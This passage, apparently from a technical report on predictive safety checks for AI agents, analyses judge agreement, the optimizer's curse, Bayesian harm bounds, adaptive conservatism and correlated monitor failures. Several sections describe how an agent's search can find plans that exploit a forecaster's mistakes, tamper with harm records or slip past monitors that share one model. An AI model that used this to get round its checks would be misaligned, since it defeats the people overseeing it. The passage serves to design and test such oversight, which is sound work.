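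Kappa also depends on how common harm is in the sample. Suppose two raters each catch 90% of harmful outcomes and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. If half the outcomes are harmful, their kappa is 0.72. If only 1% are harmful, their kappa falls to 0.13, even though their error rates are the same. High agreement on a balanced test set therefore doesn't show that the same raters would agree about which of an agent's everyday actions to block.

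Two judges can agree and both be wrong. Kovalenko and Redchych had two people and two language models decide which of 49 functions that change something are destructive. The two models agreed on 48 and the two people on 43. Anthropic made both models, so they may have agreed more often only because their training was similar.

### How consistently people and models judge harm

Model judges often agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), three people and two models labelled 80 samples of models' reasoning and answers as safe or unsafe. The average kappa between people was 0.62 for reasoning and 0.68 for answers, compared with 0.71 and 0.74 between models and people. The sample was balanced, so these figures would probably be lower in ordinary use.

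Studies of agents give similar results. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports kappas of 0.72 and 0.82 between a model and human judges, but from only 25 cases each. In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026), GPT-4o matched the majority of three people on 92.3% of 300 runs, with a weighted kappa of 0.82. The researchers had first used 50 difficult cases to adjust GPT-4o's instructions until it applied their criteria properly, and a company could do the same. GPT-4o and the three people were rating how far agents rationalised breaking safety rules, not how much harm the agents did.

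Judges agree less when the question calls for more interpretation. In *CONSCIENTIA* (2026), a simulation of agents finding their way around New York, three model judges agreed fairly well on whether an agent was pursuing its goal (alpha = 0.65), but much less on whether it was susceptible to manipulation.

People also disagree about authorisation. Three people who hadn't worked on SABench judged whether 106 changes were authorised, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.63. They reached no clear majority on 28 changes. On the other 78, the majority agreed with SABench's program 72 times. This gives the headline agreement rate of 92.3%, but those 72 changes are only 68% of the full set. In all six disagreements, the program flagged a change that the majority would have allowed.

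The most worrying results concern wording. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six models judge answers to requests for advice or decisions on matters such as credit scores and visas, and to requests concerning violence and other obvious harms. They translated all the answers into five languages and rewrote each advice answer in ten ways.

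Raw agreement can make a judge look consistent when it gives almost every answer the same verdict. When the wording of the advice changed, the model Command-A gave the same safety verdict 98.4% of the time, but its alpha was only 0.08. A judge that calls 99% of answers safe and picks the exceptions at random would agree with itself 98% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same verdict only 84.8% of the time, but its alpha was 0.65 because it called many answers unsafe and usually did so again after the rewording.

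Different models hardly agreed about the safety of this advice, with alphas between −0.04 and −0.01 in every language. They agreed more about the obvious harms, with alphas between 0.42 and 0.61. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash judged a Hindi answer unsafe because it lacked warnings, but accepted the English original, which lacked them too.

The study may overstate the effect of wording. Some of the rewrites made the advice more confident or more cautious, which could reasonably change a verdict. The judges were also fairly small or older models, and they judged advice rather than actions. But predictive checks such as SafePred describe outcomes in prose, so their verdicts could also change with the wording. One forecast might describe a deletion as "clearing expired logs" and another as "destroying the audit trail". A tester can rewrite each forecast several ways without changing the facts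 and count how many of the flagged forecasts are flagged in every version.

Zhang and colleagues found that annotators who agreed on an action's category sometimes still disagreed about whether its impact was moderate or significant. Narrower questions should reduce such disagreement. A check could ask the model whether an effect reaches outsiders and whether anyone can undo it, then apply a written rule to the answers. People would still have to agree on the rule, but they could do so once, in advance.

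Even narrow questions leave borderline cases. Kovalenko and Redchych defined a destructive function as one that reaches a third party or has an effect nobody can undo, and their four judges, two people and two models, had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.75. Both people labelled removing an empty folder as destructive and overwriting a file as not destructive, while both models did the opposite. These choices barely changed the ranking of the agents tested, but they greatly changed the counts. Claude Haiku 5.5 made 70 unrequested destructive calls by one person's labels, 145 by the other's, and 201 if one judge's label is enough to make a function count as destructive. Any of these labels would do for choosing the safest of several agents, but a company that has promised to keep such calls below 100 needs to settle the definition first.

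## Choosing an action when the forecasts are uncertain

Suppose the office agent has ten plans for freeing disk space, and a check has estimated how much harm each would do. If the agent chooses the plan with the lowest estimate, that plan will on average do more harm than forecast, even if the estimates for all ten plans are right on average. A plan can have a low estimate because it is safe or because the check underestimated its harm, and choosing the lowest estimate favours both kinds of plan.

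### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. The paper deals with estimates of value, but the arithmetic is the same for harm. Suppose all the plans are equally harmful and their forecasts have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ. The lowest forecast is then too low by an average of 0.85σ with three plans, 1.54σ with ten, and about 2.5σ with a hundred. For N plans, this average error is at most σ√(2 ln N). *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses this classical result to analyse how to choose the best of N answers from a language model.

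The effect doesn't depend on normal errors. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof, which works for harm as follows. Let hᵢ be the true harm of plan i and eᵢ its forecast. Plan j has the lowest forecast, and plan k is the one that is truly safest. Then hⱼ is at least hₖ, and eⱼ is at most eₖ, so

hⱼ − eⱼ ≥ hₖ − eₖ

The right-hand side averages zero because the forecasts are right on average and the choice of k doesn't depend on them. So the left-hand side, the amount by which the chosen plan is worse than forecast, averages zero or more.

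The error is smaller when the plans differ clearly. With three plans whose true values are one σ apart, it averages 0.54σ, and with gaps of three σ it almost disappears. Smith and Winkler published these figures in 2007 to correct their original paper, where a simulation error had put the first figure at 0.22σ. Choosing also adds less error when the forecasts share a mistake. If the forecaster wrongly assumes that the nightly backup works, all ten forecasts may be too low by the same amount. Choosing among them adds nothing to that error, but every plan may then look acceptable.

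If the plans are equally harmful, it doesn't matter which one the agent picks. But when the check compares the lowest forecast with a fixed limit, the curse can let a harmful plan pass. Suppose every plan's true harm is 2σ above the limit, so the check should block them all. If the forecast errors are independent, the chance that at least one plan passes is 2.3% with one plan, 21% with ten and 90% with a hundred. SafePred lets an agent revise its plan until a version passes or the attempts run out, which gives a bad plan several chances. Successive versions are similar, so their errors are probably correlated and the real increase is smaller.

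### Searches that learn the forecaster's mistakes

These figures assume that the agent generates plans independently of the forecaster's errors. Suppose the forecaster overlooks a disaster in one plan in a thousand. Ten plans chosen at random will include such a plan about 1% of the time. An agent that tries variations on the highest-scoring plans will find one much more often, because a plan looks unusually good when the forecaster misses its main harm. The error in the chosen plan's score can then be as large as the forecaster's worst mistake, far more than 2.5σ.

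*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) measured how often a planner finds a working plan and then replaces it with one that only looks better to its learned world model. It tested two planning methods that sample many plans, keep the ones the model rates highly, and sample again nearby. On problems for which the planner had found a working plan in some round, the failure rate of its final plan ranged from 7% to 52% in one comparison. Clipping the actions to a fixed range removed only some of the bad plans.

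*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) points out that most methods based on tree search assume the score is exact. When it is not, more searching can make the outcome worse. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term "hacking threshold" for the point beyond which stronger selection no longer improves the true result. A designer who can measure true results on a sample of tasks can find that point and limit the search accordingly.

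### Correcting the forecasts

The standard correction treats each forecast as evidence and combines it with what is already known about similar plans. Let μ be the average harm of such plans, S the standard deviation of their true harms, and σ the standard deviation of the forecast error. The corrected forecast is

μ + b(e − μ), where b = S² / (S² + σ²)

A statistical method called shrinkage moves each forecast toward the average, only slightly if the forecast is accurate and most of the way if it is noisy. *SAGE* (2026), which describes a method for improving prompts, uses shrinkage to correct the measured gains of the winning candidates.

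For example, suppose plans for freeing disk space cause an average harm of 5, with a standard deviation of 1. The check forecasts a harm of 3 for deleting files, with an error of 0.5, and a harm of 2 for emailing everyone, with an error of 2. This makes b 0.8 for the deletion and 0.2 for the email, so the corrected forecasts are 3.4 and 4.4. The email looked safer before the correction, but the deletion is the better choice. If the errors were the same size for both plans, the correction would not change their order, only whether they passed the limit.

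Ben-Haim notes that Smith and Winkler proved this method removes the curse, but he asks where the necessary distributions would come from. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) warn in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that the results are sensitive to the assumed distribution, arguably even more so after selection. A company could estimate μ and S from records of past clean-ups, but it would have no such records for a kind of plan that no agent has tried.

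Shrinkage also assumes that the forecaster's errors are random, so it won't correct for a search that finds plans the forecaster systematically overrates. One remedy is to favour plans that the agent would ordinarily produce, since the forecaster is more likely to be wrong about unusual ones. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) describes a selection rule of this kind whose performance doesn't fall as the number of candidates grows, though someone must still tune how far it may depart from ordinary outputs. Another remedy is to choose at random among several high-scoring plans, so that one overestimated score doesn't determine the choice. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tried this with models that control robots and found only a modest benefit. No single degree of randomness was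 best for both safety and task success under every type of error.

The check can also include a new forecast for the chosen plan, made with a second model whose scores weren't used in the search. If the second model's errors are independent of the first's, selecting the plan hasn't biased the new forecast. This won't help if both models make the same mistake about the plan, and it stops working if the agent keeps revising the plan until the second model also scores it well.

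### When a check beats a ban

Even a corrected forecast will sometimes be wrong, so a company has to decide whether to use a check, go without one, or forbid that kind of action. The comparison below is arithmetic with illustrative numbers, not a published result.

Suppose a harmless action is worth B, a harmful one costs H, and a fraction q of proposed actions are harmful. The check has recall r and false alarm rate f, and it blocks whatever it flags. The average value per proposed action is:

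- (1 − q)B − qH if the company allows everything
- (1 − f)(1 − q)B − (1 − r)qH if it uses the check
- 0 if it bans the action

Subtracting the first from the second shows that the check beats allowing everything when

rqH > f(1 − q)B

The left side is the harm the check prevents, and the right side is the useful work it blocks. The check beats a ban when

(1 − f)(1 − q)B > (1 − r)qH

so the useful work it allows must be worth more than the harm it misses.

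With q = 1%, r = 90%, f = 5% and B = 1, the check is the best of the three options when H is between about 5.5 and 940. The table gives the total value of 1,000 proposed actions, 10 of which are harmful.

| Cost of one harmful action | Allow everything | Use the check | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 980 | 940 | 0 |
| 100 | −10 | 841 | 0 |
| 10,000 | −99,010 | −9,060 | 0 |

The check is best for some range of H whenever it flags harmful actions more often than harmless ones. In this example, the top of the range is 171 times the bottom, but both ends depend on how common harm is. If only one action in a thousand is harmful, the range runs from about 56 to 9,490, so a company that misjudges q by a factor of ten may choose the wrong policy. Running the check also uses resources. If this lowers the payoff by 0.1 per forecast, the range for q = 1% shrinks to between about 17 and 840.

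For irreversible harm, the upper limit matters most. Suppose permanently losing a set of records is as bad as losing the benefit of 100,000 harmless deletions. If one deletion in a hundred is harmful, the check is better than a ban only if it misses fewer than about one harmful deletion in 1,060, a recall of about 99.9%. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 3,200 harmful test cases, all of which the check must flag. Even eliminating false alarms would raise the upper limit only from 940 to 990.

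Reducing the harm is usually easier. If the agent copies files to another drive before deleting them, the harm from a mistake might fall from 100,000 to 100, which would make the same check clearly worthwhile. The company can also lower q by banning the deletions most likely to be harmful and using the check for the rest. If it can do neither, it should ban the action or have a person decide, even if the check's overall accuracy is high.

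### Acting on the worst plausible theory

Recall and false alarm rates are averages over many actions, but a check made before an irreversible action needs an upper bound on the probability that this particular action will do harm. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) derived such a bound in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* for a check that uses several theories of how the world works.

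Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. If the committee votes and that member is outvoted, it may approve a harmful action. If it always follows the member who predicts the most harm, it will never underestimate the risk, but one member with a very implausible prediction can block every action. Bengio and colleagues therefore use the most pessimistic theory among those that remain plausible given the data.

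Bayes' rule gives each theory a probability after the data, called its posterior. The simplest version of the method assumes that observations are independent and come from a fixed distribution. For a proposed action, the check finds the theory with the largest value of

posterior probability × predicted probability of harm

and uses that theory's prediction. With enough data, the true theory has the highest posterior. If another theory still has a larger product, it must predict at least as much harm as the true one. Its prediction is therefore an upper bound on the true risk. The result doesn't specify how much data is enough.

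An agent's observations are rarely independent, because each action affects what it sees next. For this case, the check ranks the theories from highest to lowest posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction c of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. It then uses the highest probability of harm that any remaining theory predicts. Let p be the true theory's probability before any data. If c is less than δp, then with probability at least 1 − δ this estimate is never below the true risk of any action at any time. This holds because the true theory's posterior has at most a δ chance of ever falling below δp. As long as it doesn't, it stays above c, so the check keeps the true theory.

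Suppose the office agent wants to move a folder, and the check has three theories that were equally likely at first.

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm if the agent moves the folder |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing uses the folder | 90% | 1% |
| A minor script uses it | 8% | 5% |
| The payroll program uses it | 2% | 60% |

A check with a 10% limit would allow the move if it used the average probability of harm, which is 2.5%. With c = 0.05, the check drops the payroll theory and puts the risk at 5%, so it still allows the move. A guarantee with 95% confidence requires c to be below 0.05 × 1/3, or about 0.017. With c = 0.01, the check keeps the payroll theory, puts the risk at 60% and blocks the move.

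The bound holds for every action at once, so the optimizer's curse doesn't invalidate it. However many plans the agent considers, the risk of the plan with the lowest bound still doesn't exceed that bound. This guarantee requires the check to calculate the posteriors exactly. Bengio and colleagues expect to approximate them with neural networks, and they list as an open problem how to stop an agent from learning to find loopholes in the estimate.

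The guarantee also requires that the list of theories include the true one, which is hard to achieve when modeling an office full of people. Every theory must give a probability of harm, so somebody has to define harm or supply data about it. Bengio and colleagues discuss one way this could fail. A theory that predicts actual harm and a theory that predicts recorded harm agree as long as the records are accurate, so data can't distinguish them. If c is small enough, the check will probably keep both. It can then block an attempt to tamper with the records, provided that the theory about actual harm counts tampering as harmful.

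One experiment tested the method on a simulated machine with ten levers. The agent knew each lever's features but had to infer from the payouts which features raised the average payout. The machine exploded if a payout exceeded a threshold, so the most rewarding levers were also the most dangerous. Over 10,000 episodes of up to 25 pulls each, the results depended strongly on c. With c near 1, the method rejected few pulls and the machine often exploded. With c near 0, it rejected almost all of them, so there were few explosions and little reward. At values in between, it did about as well as averaging the theories, sometimes a little better or worse.

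There were 1,024 theories, all equally likely at first, so a 95% guarantee would need c below about 0.00005, where the method is most cautious. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as their first open problem and suggest learning from a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI and makes uncertainty over competing theories a core part of it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) applies the approach to a system that answers questions. The system compares the risk of harm from giving each answer with the risk from not answering, and withholds the answer if giving it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set threshold. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). Going from a 1% to a 2% chance of harm adds 0.70 to the log-odds, while going from 50% to 51%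 adds only 0.04, so a threshold of 0.5 would block the first increase but allow the second. People describe the harmful events in ordinary language, and the system considers several interpretations so that it can act on a cautious one.

### Adjusting caution after each loss

Another approach is to start with a rough idea of how cautious to be and correct it from experience. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, propose a method called Calibrated Collective Oversight. It needs a fallback action a₀, such as doing nothing or asking a person, and several overseers, which can be small language models or any other programs that score actions. If vᵢ(s, a) is overseer i's score for action a in state s, the penalty is

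Δ(s, a) = Σᵢ |vᵢ(s, a) − vᵢ(s, a₀)|

This has the same form as attainable utility preservation, but with overseers' scores in place of auxiliary objectives. The agent takes the action with the highest value of

U(s, a) − λₜΔ(s, a)

where U is the agent's own score for the action and λₜ is the conservatism parameter at step t. After the action, someone or something reports a loss ℓₜ between 0 and 1, and the method updates λ:

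λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α)

Here α is the loss rate the company will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustments. If both are 0.1, a harmful action with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.09, and each harmless action lowers it by 0.01. Nine harmless actions therefore cancel one harmful one, and the loss rate over those ten actions is 10%.

The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. After T steps,

average loss = α + (λ_T − λ₀) / (ηT)

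Let λ̄ be a level of λ at which the agent always chooses the fallback. If the fallback causes no loss, λ falls whenever it is above λ̄, so it can never exceed λ̄ + η as long as it starts no higher than that. Substituting this for λ_T gives

average loss ≤ α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1) / T

The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the situations the agent meets. It can be loose at first. With λ̄ = 1, λ₀ = 0 and η = 0.1, the extra term is 0.11 after 100 steps and 0.011 after 1,000.

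Overman and Bayati tested the method on two games from MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventures in which players can often get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the games, and five overseers running on the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each option for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The games have no option to do nothing, so the fallback was the option with the fewest ethical violations. The loss was the number of violations above that minimum. The table gives averages over ten runs of 100 steps.

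| Rule | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always use the fallback | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

Violation rates stayed within about three percentage points of the targets. This is weaker evidence for the overseers than it seems, because the update rule pushes the rate down towards the target whenever a large enough λ makes the agent use the fallback. The overseers are meant to preserve reward by picking out the right actions to override. They can be compared with an agent that switches at random between the fallback and its preferred action. If reward and violations both rose in proportion to how often that agent took its preferred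 action, it would earn about 45 in *Hero of Kendrickstone* at a violation rate of 10.9%, and about 301 in *Pendragon Rising* at 8.2%. The method earned 49 and 332. It beat this estimate in five of the six cases, but mostly by less than the reported variation between runs.

Another instance of Sonnet 4.5 counted the violations. Its count determined both the fallback and the loss, so any violation it missed was left out of both.

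### Observed losses and rare catastrophes

The guarantee depends on someone observing the losses. Overman and Bayati show that random errors in the reported losses matter less over time if they average zero, but a consistent bias doesn't fade. If people notice only half of the office agent's harmful actions, the method will hold the noticed ones to 10%, but the true rate can be 20%. Harms that nobody notices, such as an email that damages a colleague's reputation, don't affect λ.

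A short delay is less serious. If every loss becomes known within D steps, the bound rises by D/T. But if an auditor discovers a missing file three years later, and the agent takes 100 actions on each of 250 working days a year, D is 75,000. The bound is then almost uninformative until the agent has taken several times that many actions.

The overseers also have to notice a difference between harmful actions and the fallback. If they all give a harmful action the same score as the fallback, its penalty is zero and no value of λ will prevent it. If the penalty is small but not zero, preventing the action requires a very large λ, which will also block many harmless actions.

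Even if all these conditions hold, the guarantee covers only the long-run average. The loss for one step can't exceed 1, so deleting the company's only archive counts the same as any other action with a loss of 1. A target of 5% allows about fifty such losses in a thousand steps. The method also responds only after a loss, and in the MACHIAVELLI tests it began with no penalty (λ = 0). Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes and recommend monitoring individual actions as well.

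A long safe period can make the agent less careful. With α and η both at 0.1, a thousand harmless steps lower λ by 10. It would then take 111 harmful actions in a row to restore λ, and the average loss over the whole run would still be about 10%. Keeping λ at or above zero, as Overman and Bayati do in another experiment, limits this effect without weakening the bound. The agent can still become less careful during a quiet year and then move a folder it should have left alone.

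### What makes a fallback safe

Both a ban and Calibrated Collective Oversight rely on the agent having a safe fallback. For the office agent, leaving the files alone and asking the manager is usually safe, but not halfway through moving a database, or if the disk will fill up overnight and stop the mail server. Overman and Bayati's proof holds for an imperfect fallback if the fallback's loss rate is no higher than the target, but a company that accepts almost no permanent loss needs a fallback that almost never causes any.

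An agent can do a lot to keep a safe fallback available. For example, it can copy a database, confirm that the copy works and only then switch over, so that it can stop harmlessly after each step. Before each step, a predictive check can forecast both the step's outcome and what would happen if the agent stopped immediately afterwards. If stopping would do damage, the agent shouldn't begin unless it has good reason to expect that it can finish.

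Asking a person is a good fallback for ordinary mistakes. In the example with 1,000 proposed actions, the check flags about 50 harmless ones and 9 harmful ones. If a person reviews these 59 and always decides correctly, the company recovers all the useful work that the check would have blocked. The review is worthwhile if each question costs less than about 85% of the value of a harmless action. But the tenth harmful action, which the check missed, still goes ahead.

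If an agent could permanently destroy a company's records, it should ask a person for approval before every permanent deletion, whatever the forecast. Someone who approves these requests without reading them will catch none of the harmful deletions, so the requests must be few enough and detailed enough for a person to judge each one properly.

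## How errors add up over many actions and kinds of action

A predictive check stops a harmful action only if the world model forecasts the harm, the evaluation covers the value at stake and the judgement rates the outcome as unacceptable. As an illustration, suppose the office agent's check gets each of these steps right for 90% of harmful actions, and the decision rule adds no mistakes. The share of harmful actions that get through then depends on whether the three steps fail on the same actions.

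### Combining the links

If the failures are independent, the check catches 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 of the harmful actions, or 73%, and misses 27%. If all the links fail on the same actions, it misses only 10%. If no two links ever fail on the same action, it misses 30%. For links with failure rates f₁, f₂ and f₃,

max(f₁, f₂, f₃) ≤ share missed ≤ f₁ + f₂ + f₃

A check can't be more reliable than its least reliable step, so perfecting another step may not help much. If the steps fail independently, a flawless world model would reduce the share missed from 27% to 19%.

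A tester can avoid assuming independence by measuring the links in order. The tester finds how often the world model forecasts the harm, then how often the evaluation covers it when the forecast is right, then how often the judgement is right when both of the others are. Multiplying those rates gives the exact share caught. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a framework for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, applies the same rule to losses:

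expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given failure) × average severity, given both

Testing each step separately can overstate how well the whole process works. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on work such as issuing refunds and updating medical records. On one set of cases, three agents were right at least 95% of the time when they only had to say whether a proposed action should go ahead, but they succeeded in at most 52% of the same cases when they had to gather the evidence and act on it themselves. Most of the failures happened because the agents stopped investigating too early or acted before they had the facts. A judge that does well with complete descriptions may likewise do badly with forecasts that leave things out.

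### One model in every role

If the same language model handles every link, the links are likely to fail on the same actions. For example, a model that doesn't connect a public list of large folders with embarrassment will leave embarrassment out of its forecast, and it probably won't look for it when evaluating and judging the outcome. Within one check, this overlap adds no harm, because an action does no more harm by getting past three failed links than by getting past one.

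When a company adds a second check as a backup, it matters how many harmful actions both checks miss. If two complete checks each miss 27% of harmful actions and their failures are independent, both miss about 7%. If they run on the same model, both may miss the same 27%. For checks with miss rates f and g, the share that both miss lies between max(0, f + g − 1) and min(f, g). Srivastava recommends planning for this whole range unless tests show that the failures are independent.

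Switching to a different model helps less than it would if models' errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong and measured how often they chose the same wrong answer. Their errors were correlated, more strongly for models from the same developer and for more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as they become more capable.

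*The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes an investment system in which 21 agents each build a portfolio and another agent oversees them. The paper warns that if the agents all share one base model, the apparent diversification could become "a single hidden bet". It recommends using models from several developers alongside calculations that don't use a language model. The office agent's check could likewise use an ordinary program to search configuration files for a folder's name.

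### Expected harm and the chance of any harm

Suppose 1% of the office agent's actions are harmful and the check misses 27% of those. Over 200 actions, the expected number of uncaught harms is 200 × 0.01 × 0.27, or 0.54. If the harms occur independently, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.0027)²⁰⁰ ≈ 42%

With a miss rate of 10% the chance would be 18%, and with 30% it would be 45%.

Let Xᵢ be 1 if action i does uncaught harm and 0 otherwise. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, even when the Xᵢ are dependent, so among 200 actions with a 0.27% chance each, the expected number that do uncaught harm is 0.54. The chance that at least one does uncaught harm depends on how the Xᵢ are related.

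| How uncaught harms occur | Expected number | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.54 | 42% |
| In batches of 20 actions that are all harmful or all harmless | 0.54 | 2.7% |
| Never more than one in 200 actions | 0.54 | 54% |

An agent that applies the same mistaken assumption to 20 folders is in the second row. It rarely does harm, but when it does, it damages all 20 at once.

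Which number matters depends on the harm. The company mostly cares about the expected number of misplaced files if somebody can restore them, because that number determines the cost of restoring them. For the loss of its only archive, it cares about the chance that this happens at all.

Adding up the expected harm of each action can also give the wrong total. If two actions would each destroy the same archive, the sum counts the archive twice. Srivastava notes that when losses overlap, the true expected loss lies between the largest single expected loss and the sum. The probabilities must also describe the conditions in which the agent will act. If an early mistake makes later ones more likely, error rates measured on fresh tasks will be too low.

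### When the mix of actions changes

A check usually works better in some action domains than in others. The table gives illustrative figures for the office agent. "Influencing people" means actions meant to change what colleagues do, such as persuading them to clear out their folders.

| Action domain | Harms caught | Actions in January | Actions in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing files | 95% | 100 | 50 |
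| Sending messages | 80% | 60 | 30 |
| Moving money | 90% | 30 | 20 |
| Influencing people | 40% | 10 | 100 |

If the same share of actions is harmful in every domain, the check catches 87% of harms in January and 65% in June, even though the check itself hasn't changed. If 1% of actions are harmful and errors are independent, the chance of at least one uncaught harm in 200 actions rises from 23% in January to 51% in June.

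Harm is unlikely to be equally common everywhere. If domain d has n_d actions, a share h_d of them are harmful and the check catches a share R_d of those, the overall rate is

Σ n_d h_d R_d / Σ n_d h_d

If 3% of attempts to influence people are harmful and 1% of other actions are, the overall rate falls from 83% in January to 52% in June.

*SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that harm rates differed moderately between types of harm. The study tested 13 models as coding agents on 716 tasks, each in a project folder that contained a hazard. Among runs in which the agent accomplished something useful, the share that did harm ranged from 63% in tasks about tampering with code to 82% in tasks about unauthorised access. Because every task contained a hazard, these rates are far higher than in ordinary work, and the differences between categories may not hold there either.

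An overall rate can also hide an improvement. Suppose the company upgrades the check before June, so that it catches 96%, 82%, 91% and 45% of harms in the four domains. The check is now better in every domain, but its overall rate falls from 87% in January to 68% in June. The company should report the rate for each domain and recalculate the overall rate whenever the agent's work changes.

Each domain therefore needs its own test cases. If a tester collects 200 harmful cases in January's proportions, only ten of them involve influencing people. If four of those ten are caught, the true catch rate for such cases could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. For June's work, that uncertainty alone would put the overall catch rate anywhere between 51% and 82%.

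### Whether calibration and safety transfer

Testing in every domain is expensive, so it would be useful if a check that worked well on files could be trusted with messages or payments. For calibration, there is a mathematical reason to doubt this. Suppose a forecaster's probabilities are accurate for file actions, 1% of which are harmful. Among message actions, 5% are harmful, but the forecaster distinguishes harmful from harmless ones just as well. By Bayes' rule, the correct odds of harm for a message are

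stated odds × (0.05/0.95) / (0.01/0.99)

or about 5.2 times the stated odds. A stated risk of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. After the correction, the risk is 37%. A company that knows how common harm is in the new domain can make this correction, but it won't fix a forecaster that also distinguishes harmful actions less well there.

Studies have reached different results on whether methods for estimating a language model's confidence work on new kinds of task. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) describes a method that learned to estimate how likely a model was to be right by training on mathematics problems, and stayed well calibrated on factual questions. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) reports that a calibrator trained on varied records of agents' work achieved the lowest calibration error on GAIA, a test set of a kind it wasn't trained on. But *Future Confidence Distillation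 in Large Language Models* (2026) found no stable benefit when researchers moved a confidence estimator between factual recall, logic and mathematics.

Even the successes are too imprecise for estimating the risk of rare harms. When the method from *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* moved between versions of a model at different stages of training, its stated confidence was off by an average of 9 to 12 percentage points. This may be good enough for deciding whether to trust an answer, but a check that distinguishes a 0.1% risk from a 1% risk must be far more precise.

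Calibration can also fail for a new agent doing the same kind of work. Cao (2026), in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, tested a predictor that estimates partway through a coding task whether the agent will succeed. For each of ten agents, the predictor was trained without that agent's runs. Most calibration errors were similar across agents. But in high-confidence predictions that GPT-5-mini would succeed, the predictor's confidence exceeded the actual success rate by about 14 percentage points. Its confidence that Claude Opus 4.6 would fail was too high by about 11 points. Correcting for each agent's overall success rate didn't remove either error. A second set of coding tasks neither confirmed nor ruled out the pattern, partly because no prediction for GPT-5-mini in that set reached the confidence needed to forecast a success.

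Safe behaviour seems to transfer best when the danger is an attack. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) set up a defence against harmful requests spread over several turns using 55 tasks about files, then tested it on eight other kinds of tool, including a database, a forum and an online shop. At most 13.3% of attacks succeeded with any tool or model. *SafeCoEvo* (2026) found strong transfer to unfamiliar attacks but only limited gains on unfamiliar safety problems. An attacker's instruction may look much the same in an email as in a file, but a careless payment and a careless deletion cause very different harms.

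Wang and colleagues report that SafeMCP, the check that removes dangerous tools, worked more generally. On a test set that SafeMCP wasn't specially trained for, an agent using it scored 77.6% for safety, compared with 31.2% without it. That score doesn't measure useful work, which had fallen slightly on ToolEmu.

Models that label actions safe or unsafe often do poorly on unfamiliar data. *AgentDoG* (2026) reports that safety filters developed for chat missed many risks in agents' work, and one caught fewer than 10% of them. *DRAFT* (2026) trained such models on one set of agent runs and tested them on others. On one test set, a conventionally trained model gave nearly every run the same verdict, while a model trained with DRAFT's own method did better. Both did well on another set, but its runs closely resembled the training data, so that result is weak evidence that either model can handle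 unfamiliar data.

Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, suggest that part of the difficulty comes from safety itself. They trained agents to imitate either a teacher that took precautions or one that ignored safety, then measured how much the agents' actions differed from the teacher's.

| Setting | Teacher | Error on familiar tasks | Error on new tasks |
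|---|---|---|---|
| Flying a simulated drone | Avoids danger zones | 0.61 | 145 |
| | Copes with disturbances | 0.71 | 194 |
| | Ignores safety | 0.33 | 25 |
| Managing customer records | Takes precautions | 16.5 | 25.9 |
| | Ignores safety | 15.8 | 16.9 |

If a drone's target moves a little, the direct course to it changes only a little, but the safe course may change completely if the target is now behind a danger zone. Slutzky and colleagues prove that, for a simple class of control problems and under certain conditions, the best safe controller can change much more sharply with the task than the best controller that ignores safety. Their bound doesn't guarantee a difference in every case. The experiments measured imitation rather than harm, and the agent managing customer records ran on a very small language model. The results still give a company reason to doubt that an agent that has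 learned a new task has also learned to do it safely.

These studies mostly concern files, code, websites and attacks, and provide little evidence about influencing people, where the office agent's check is weakest. A company can use results from another domain to choose a promising check, but it should measure the check's error rates again in the new domain before relying on them.

### Small effects that add up

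Suppose the office agent emails four hundred colleagues a reminder to clear out their folders, and each spends half a minute reading it. The reminder wastes about 3.3 hours of work in total. If the check allows any action that wastes less than five hours, it allows the reminder. Sixty reminders waste 200 hours, and by then many colleagues have stopped reading the agent's emails. The check forecasts each reminder's effect correctly, but the harm comes from all sixty together.

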